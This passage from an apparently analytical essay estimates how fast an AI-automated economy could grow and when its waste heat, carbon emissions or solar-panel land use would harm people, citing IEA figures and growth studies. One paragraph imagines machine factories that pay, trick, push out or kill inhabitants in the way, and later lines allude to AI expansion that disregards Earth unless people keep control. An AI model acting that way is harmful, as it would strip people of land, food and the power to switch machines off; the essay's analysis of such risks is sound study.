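Regulation can also come late. In Memphis, Tennessee, Elon Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines at its data centre for about a year before the county health department issued a permit for 15 of them in July 2025. Residents blamed the turbines for worse air. The city said its tests had found no dangerous levels of pollution, but critics pointed out that the tests did not measure ozone. More such disputes seem likely, because US developers have planned or proposed 47 gigawatts of gas power at data-centre sites, partly to avoid waiting for a grid connection.

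Data-centre companies show real but slight care for the environment. They have signed contracts for renewable power equal to almost half of what the industry uses, and many have voluntary environmental targets. The agency still expects emissions from powering data centres to double to about 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, around 2 per cent of all emissions from electricity generation.

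Switching off data centres for a few hours is the clearest case of an inexpensive way to spare others that companies mostly ignore. The IEA calculates that existing power systems could supply all the new data centres expected by 2035 if these could cut their demand for 0.1 to 1 per cent of the year, or 9 to 88 hours. A company would lose at most about 1 per cent of its computing. But equipment that costs $45,000 a kilowatt and has to pay for itself in five years must earn about a dollar per kilowatt every hour, more than ten times the usual cost of the electricity. A firm that considers only its own accounts will keep its machines running through all but the most extreme price rises, so grid operators have started to offer faster connections to data centres that agree to cut back when asked.

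## How much growth the Earth could absorb before people were harmed

Data centres use about a quarter of 1 per cent of the world's energy, far too little to heat the planet directly. If AI ran an economy and kept expanding it, its energy use might not stay that small. Even if the AI bought all its land fairly and never attacked anyone, the economy would eventually grow large enough for its heat to make the Earth unlivable if the expansion continued, because almost all the energy that people or machines use ends up as heat.

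### The Earth's heat budget

The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its whole surface, and radiates the same amount back into space. The power it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so if something adds heat, the surface warms until the extra heat escapes. The world economy's 20 terawatts, spread over the whole planet, comes to

(20 × 10¹² W) / (5.1 × 10¹⁴ m²) ≈ 0.04 W/m²

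Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, get the same figure from energy use in 2022. The greenhouse gases and other pollution that people have put into the air have roughly seventy times as much effect as waste heat. Cowern and Ahn (2008), in *Thermal emissions and climate change*, complained that climate projections left waste heat out, but this makes little difference at its present level.

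If energy use rose a hundredfold, to 2,000 terawatts, waste heat would reach about 4 watts per square metre, close to the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. For a small change, the fourth-power law gives a warming of

ΔT ≈ T × ΔF / 4F = 288 × 4 / (4 × 240) ≈ 1.2°C

where T is the Earth's average surface temperature in kelvin, F is the sunlight it absorbs and ΔF is the added heat. The real warming would probably be greater. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground. With such feedbacks included, the IPCC's 2021 assessment put the warming from doubled carbon dioxide at about 3°C, and probably between 2.5 and 4. The same amount of waste heat should have a broadly similar effect, though it would be worse near the machines.

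Most people could survive 3°C of warming, but harvests would suffer. Chuang Zhao and colleagues estimated in 2017 that each degree cuts maize yields by about 7 per cent, wheat by 6 and rice by 3 if farmers don't adapt. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated in 2010 that about 7°C of warming would at times make some places too hot and humid for anyone to survive outdoors for long, and that 11 or 12°C would do the same to most of the areas where people now live.

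### Seven doublings

A hundredfold rise is fewer than seven doublings. The table shows when waste heat would cause various amounts of warming, starting from today's energy use and ignoring feedbacks. The last three rows use Balbi and Lingam's thresholds, which range from damage to living things up to the eventual loss of liquid water.

| Warming | Energy use (terawatts) | Years at 1% growth | Years at 3% growth | Years at one doubling a year |
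| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2°C | 2,000 | 460 | 156 | 6.6 |
| 6°C | 10,500 | 630 | 210 | 9 |
| 12°C | 22,000 | 700 | 240 | 10 |
| 42°C | 89,000 | 840 | 280 | 12 |

Balbi and Lingam likewise conclude that a planet like the Earth would become uninhabitable in under 1,000 years at around 1 per cent growth. In *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018) also estimate that using about 22,000 terawatts would warm the Earth by 12°C. They expect the world to reach that level of use by 2370 if energy use grows by 2 per cent a year, and point out that slower growth would only postpone the limit.

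Uncertainty about the climate matters little here compared with the growth rate. If feedbacks make each watt warm the planet two and a half times as much, warming reaches 12°C at about 8,000 terawatts instead of 22,000. An economy that doubles every year would get there only about a year and a half sooner.

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) uses a much higher limit, the point at which waste heat brings the Earth's surface to 100°C. Nearly everyone would be dead long before the surface got that hot, though by the formula used for the table, reaching 100°C would take only about three more doublings after 12°C of warming.

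Temperature would also be a poor warning in a fast expansion, because the sea takes time to heat up. Suppose only the top 70 metres of the sea have to warm, and 4 watts per square metre eventually causes 3°C of warming. An economy that doubled every year would have warmed the planet by only about 0.7°C when it reached 2,000 terawatts. By the time the warming reached 3°C, the economy would be more than four times larger. If it then stopped growing but kept running, the planet would go on warming to about 13°C. People who waited for clear evidence of harm would have to shut down most of the machines, rather than just stop building more.

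### How fast industry could double

World output currently doubles about every twenty years. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that it could double every year with present production methods, assuming artificial general intelligence (AGI) and robots for it to control. AGI here means AI that can do the work people can do at a competitive cost.

Binder uses US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another, along with figures for the equipment each industry holds, to calculate how fast the whole system could grow if robots and computers replaced the workers and all output went into copying the system. He finds that it could double in about a year. The calculation is possible because factories can make robots and computers but not human workers. People now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because there would be nobody to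 staff many more factories.

He expects a slow start, because today's economy makes few robots and few of the machines that build them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. If the whole world followed that path and then doubled its generation every year, it would reach 2,000 terawatts between ten and eleven years after AGI. Without fossil fuels, each doubling would take closer to two years, and reaching that level would take about fifteen years.

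*The AI industrial explosion part 1*, from the longer series behind the article, notes that other estimates that assume full automation also come out at around a year. One is a 2025 analysis by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. A later instalment, *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, estimates how fast the energy supply could grow with better technology. Today's solar panels are heavy because they have to last 25 years, and they take about a year to produce the energy used to make them. A panel that had to last only one year could be a thin plastic film, unrolled across the ground and stapled down. With such panels, energy production could double in ten days to a month, even allowing for the factories and transport delays.

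That calculation shows only that energy need not limit economic growth. Robots and computer chips require longer supply chains, and Binder accepts that they might take longer to multiply. The film also needs iodine and caesium, and known reserves of both would run out at around 100 terawatts. By his own figures, the world's known copper resources would run out at about 1,700 terawatts, with panels covering less than a third of the land, though he expects copper to become a problem only once they cover most of it. Aluminium could replace much of the copper.

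### Reasons to expect slower growth

Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Binder replies that this amounts to predicting that AI will not automate everything, which may be right. The person who reposted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a podcast interview with Binder, thought his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That seems fair, because calculating the maximum speed of growth doesn't show whether anyone will build an economy that reaches it.

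Readers of the first instalment suggested several things that could slow growth. Chip factories are extremely complicated and take years to build. Some metals are scarce, and one reader calculated that producing today's supply of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the entire economy produces, though people would use less of both as prices rose.

Another reader asked who would buy a car every other day. If every factory ultimately serves human customers, production can grow only as fast as people want more things. The reply was to imagine building automated factories on an alien planet with some unimportant native animals. The factories can multiply whether or not the animals want what they make, and if the animals live on top of something useful, the builder can pay them, trick them, push them out or kill them. But this answer assumes that people have already lost control,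 or that whoever controls the machines has a goal without limit, such as winning an arms race. If people stay in charge and mostly want comfortable lives, the objection about demand is a good one.

People might also choose to slow down. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, a 2024 interview, the host suggests that people who had become ten or a hundred times richer in a few years would have much more to lose and might accept slower growth for the sake of safety. However, the economist Phil Trammell warns in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI* that new goods can make people less willing to give up consumption for safety. Shulman replies to the host that some country would allow the factories even if others banned them, because it could grow enormously rich and perhaps militarily dominant. This is a strong argument against relying on national bans, but a weaker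 one against an agreement among the few countries that can make advanced chips.

Others argue from physics that growth has to end. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* predicts that growth rates will fall close to zero, partly because silicon chips are nearing their limits. According to Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, energy use can keep growing for a century or two at most, and efficiency can only about double. On his blog Do the Math, Murphy calculated that at 2.3 per cent growth a year, human energy use would match the Sun's whole output within 1,400 years, and that the Earth's surface would then have to be hotter than the Sun's. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach that level in 44 years. These arguments show that growth must stop, but it could still be very fast until then.

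How much more energy-efficient a machine economy could become depends on what it does. Iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that chemistry allows, and that ratio has hardly changed in decades. Computing has far more room to improve. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that chips could do about 200 times as much calculation per joule with present technology, and perhaps a million times as much near the physical limit. An economy that mostly ran computations could therefore grow a great deal without heating the planet, unlike one that mostly built things.

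### Coal, reactors and solar panels

The first harm to people would depend on the energy source. Fossil fuels add carbon dioxide as well as heat. Waste heat stops as soon as someone switches the machines off, but *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (Hein and Rudelle, 2020) treats the warming from carbon dioxide as irreversible for at least 1,000 years after emissions stop.

Because carbon dioxide accumulates, slow growth in fossil-fuel use causes more warming by the time it reaches a given level than fast growth does. People emit nearly 40 billion tonnes a year, and the IPCC estimates that every trillion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45°C. If fossil-fuel use grew by 3 per cent a year, it would add another 1.5°C in a little over forty years, by which time it would be less than four times today's level. If it doubled every year, it would reach about sixty times today's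 level before adding that much.

Air would become dangerous sooner than that where nobody filtered the smoke, since pollution from fossil fuels already kills very large numbers of people each year. But burning all the known fossil carbon, at least 7,500 billion tonnes, would use up only about 2 per cent of the oxygen in the air, so Critch's companies could not make people run out of oxygen by burning fuel alone.

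Nuclear plants avoid the smoke and carbon dioxide but still add heat, and fusion would do the same. A typical reactor turns about a third of its heat into electricity, so 2,000 terawatts of heat would yield only about 670 terawatts of electricity. Satellites could collect sunlight and beam the power down, leaving most of the waste heat in space. Hein and Rudelle see no obvious limit to how much power could arrive this way, but the economy would still turn that power into heat on Earth. If receivers on the ground lost 15 per cent, the same 2,000 terawatts of heat would allow 1,700 terawatts of electricity. That is much more than nuclear power would allow, but an economy doubling every year would use up the difference in less than a year and a half.

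With reactors or beamed power, rising temperatures would be the first threat to human needs, and harvests would suffer well before the heat itself endangered most people. Reactors also need more room than they seem to, because the machines they power give off heat. If machines using 2,000 terawatts all stood in an area the size of Egypt, they would release about 2,000 watts per square metre, more than eight times the sunlight that an average square metre of the Earth absorbs. They would have to spread out or release their heat into the sea.

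Solar panels on the ground use energy that was arriving anyway, as *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) points out, but they can still add heat. Balbi and Lingam note that dark panels absorb light that the ground would have reflected. At a sunny site that receives 200 watts per square metre, a panel might deliver 40 watts of electricity and reflect a tenth of the light. If the site is pale sand that reflects 35 per cent, the panel adds 50 watts of heat, more than the electricity it delivers. On darker farmland that reflects 20 per cent, it adds only 20 watts, so building in deserts instead spares food production but heats the planet more.

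Land would still run out first. Panels supplying 2,000 terawatts would cover 100 million square kilometres, about two-thirds of all land, at the 20 watts per square metre used earlier for modest sunlight. Even at 40 watts, they would cover a third. Barren land makes up about 17 million square kilometres, which could supply between 340 and 680 terawatts, or 17 to 34 times the energy people use today. If panels went on barren land first, they would fill it after four or five doublings of energy use. The next doubling would require about another 17 million square kilometres, more than all the world's cropland.

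On this path, people would lose the land that feeds them about two doublings before waste heat reached 4 watts per square metre. Floating panels would not postpone this for long. Covering the entire ocean as well as all the land would add less than two doublings of the economy, and it would cut off the light to the plankton that feed the sea's fish.

Estimates of how much energy the Earth can supply often ignore whether people would be harmed. Davidson and colleagues think that ground-based solar power could raise energy use about 3,000-fold, but that would take roughly half of all the sunlight the Earth absorbs. They set human constraints aside, so their figure is a limit for machines and a poor guide to what people could tolerate. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman suggests that the Earth could sustain a million watts per person, or 8,000 terawatts in total. Generating that much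 power with reactors would cause around 12°C of warming, including feedbacks. Solar panels delivering 40 watts per square metre would need an area larger than all the world's land.

Heat is probably easier to remedy than a shortage of land. Reflecting 1.7 per cent of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, with mirrors in space or a thin haze in the upper air, would cancel 4 watts per square metre of heating, and the loss of light would hardly affect crops. But there is no similar remedy that would let wheat grow under a solar farm covering the whole field.

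Shulman also suggests sharing out the right to emit heat, perhaps according to each country's population. If the world set a limit of 2,000 terawatts and divided it equally among eight billion people, each would have 250 kilowatts, about a hundred times what the average person uses now. People who could no longer earn a wage could support themselves by selling most of that allowance to the machines' owners. The scheme would work only if somebody could switch off machines that exceeded the limit.

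### Moving industry off the Earth

Industry in space would need no farmland and could radiate its heat away from the planet. Shulman estimates that the rest of the solar system has about two billion times the Earth's solar energy and capacity to get rid of heat, which is enough for 31 more doublings.

Lifting a whole economy into orbit is not feasible. SpaceX's current satellites weigh 20 kilograms per kilowatt, and at that ratio 2,000 terawatts of solar power would weigh 40 billion tonnes. A rocket like the company's Starship burns roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane to lift 100 tonnes, so lifting that mass would take 400 million launches and more natural gas than the world uses in a century.

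A more practical plan is to launch some factories and have them build more from rock on the Moon or the asteroids. Suppose the first shipment weighed 10 million tonnes, which would take 100,000 launches, and ran on half a terawatt. The factories would need to double twelve times to reach 2,000 terawatts. That would take twelve years if they doubled every year, or one year if they doubled every month.

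Nobody has built a self-copying factory on Earth or on an asteroid, so the doubling time is a guess. Greenblatt's estimate that saving the planet would delay an AI by less than a year seems to require close to monthly doubling, or a move into space that began well before the Earth filled up. A company competing with a rival on Earth could not wait twelve years, even if a patient AI could.

The move also protects people only if the machines use their power in space. If they beamed it to factories on Earth, the factories would release it there as heat.

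After those 31 doublings, the machines would catch about 1 per cent of the Sun's light. If they spread their collectors evenly around the Sun, the Earth would lose 1 per cent of its sunlight too and cool by nearly 2°C. Three doublings later it would lose 8 per cent and become much colder than in the last ice age, so crops would fail unless the machines left the hole Yudkowsky described.
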